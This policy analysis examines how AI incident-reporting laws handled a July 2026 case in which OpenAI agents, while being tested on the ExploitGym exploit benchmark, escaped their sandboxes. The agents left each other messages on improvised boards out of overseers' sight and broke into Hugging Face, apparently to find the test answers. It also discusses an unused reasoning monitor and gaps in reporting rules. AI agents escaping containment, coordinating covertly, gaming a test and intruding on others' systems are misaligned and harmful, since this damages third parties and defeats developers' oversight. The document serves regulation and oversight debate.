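These rules had their first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its own models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, which carry out many steps on their own, in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The models got out, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the problems.

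The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes the tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents use exposed passwords and unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems |
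| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings |

OpenAI went public on 21 July, the day after it learned that its models were responsible for the hack. Counting from 20 July, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline on 25 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also reported the hack to the AI Office.

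A reporting deadline starts only when a company knows about an incident. One OpenAI team had seen agents doing forbidden things in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know what this meant. OpenAI has accepted that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. A shorter deadline would not make a company recognise an incident sooner, and a strict one could give staff a reason not to look closely. A rule that also covered near misses would have had a better chance of prompting an earlier report, because it is alarming when agents reach the internet from a sealed test, even if they do no damage.

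California had defensible grounds for deciding that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, a decision covered in Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Nobody died, and no one has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. Only the clause on deception comes close to applying. Arguably, the exemption for tests should not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking but not escape. But the state would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill.

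The European definition covered this incident, but OpenAI seems to have read it narrowly in other cases. On 11 September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the AI Office knew of the matter but had received no formal report. Nor had OpenAI reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a flaw. If so, it may have had nothing serious to report, but the Office could hardly judge that because it heard about the case from outsiders. On 16 September OpenAI announced a new internal process for faster reporting.

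OpenAI invited outside investigators into the company after the July incident. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the account by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused on 7 to 13 July, which includes the attack but not the warnings in May. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is better access than any regulator is known to have had, but OpenAI could have refused it.

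### Models that nobody has released

The agents that caused most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the model was "never intended for public release". The EU code's deadline for a model report and SB 53's requirement for a transparency report both depend on a release, so neither applied.

It is disputed whether the rest of the AI Act applied to the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Commission's inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from testing. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. It argues that the drafters had a finished product in mind, whereas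 a model in training can already act on its own and cause harm.

The Commission could answer that the Act's exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. OpenAI could reply that it never planned to test anything there. The Commission could also avoid the question of unreleased models by basing its case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that July. Agents running on Sol also took part in the incident, reproducing one exploit and copying private test data into public view. But the next incident may involve only a research model, and the Commission would then have to rely on the weaker arguments. It could still cite its guidelines, under which a developer's duties begin with a model's main training, but that helps most with a model that eventually goes on sale.

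The omission matters because companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal agents with permission to change code or start training runs. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. An accurate safety report on the public product would therefore have contained almost nothing about the danger inside the company. OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads agents' written reasoning, but it had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

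Under SB 53, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries every three months that cover internal use. A company's framework must also explain how the company reviews catastrophic risks before it uses a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively", and that officials get summaries without the test data behind them. The law also does not specify which changes a developer must report between summaries.

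Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had sent a summary on 30 June 2026. By then, agents had been leaving each other messages for seven weeks, and one team had known for about a month, but the break-in at Hugging Face was still ten days away. A summary that mentioned the messages could have led an official to ask about them. But the relevant managers did not understand their importance, so OpenAI would probably have left them out without any dishonesty. The next summary would have been due at the end of September, ten weeks after the public found out.

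More frequent summaries would help a little. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An inspector with similar access at OpenAI could have read the agents' messages in May. The inspector might have missed what the messages meant too, but wouldn't have had an evaluation to finish or a launch to protect.

Congress has so far considered a narrower rule. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, citing the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other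 structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a structured test, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.
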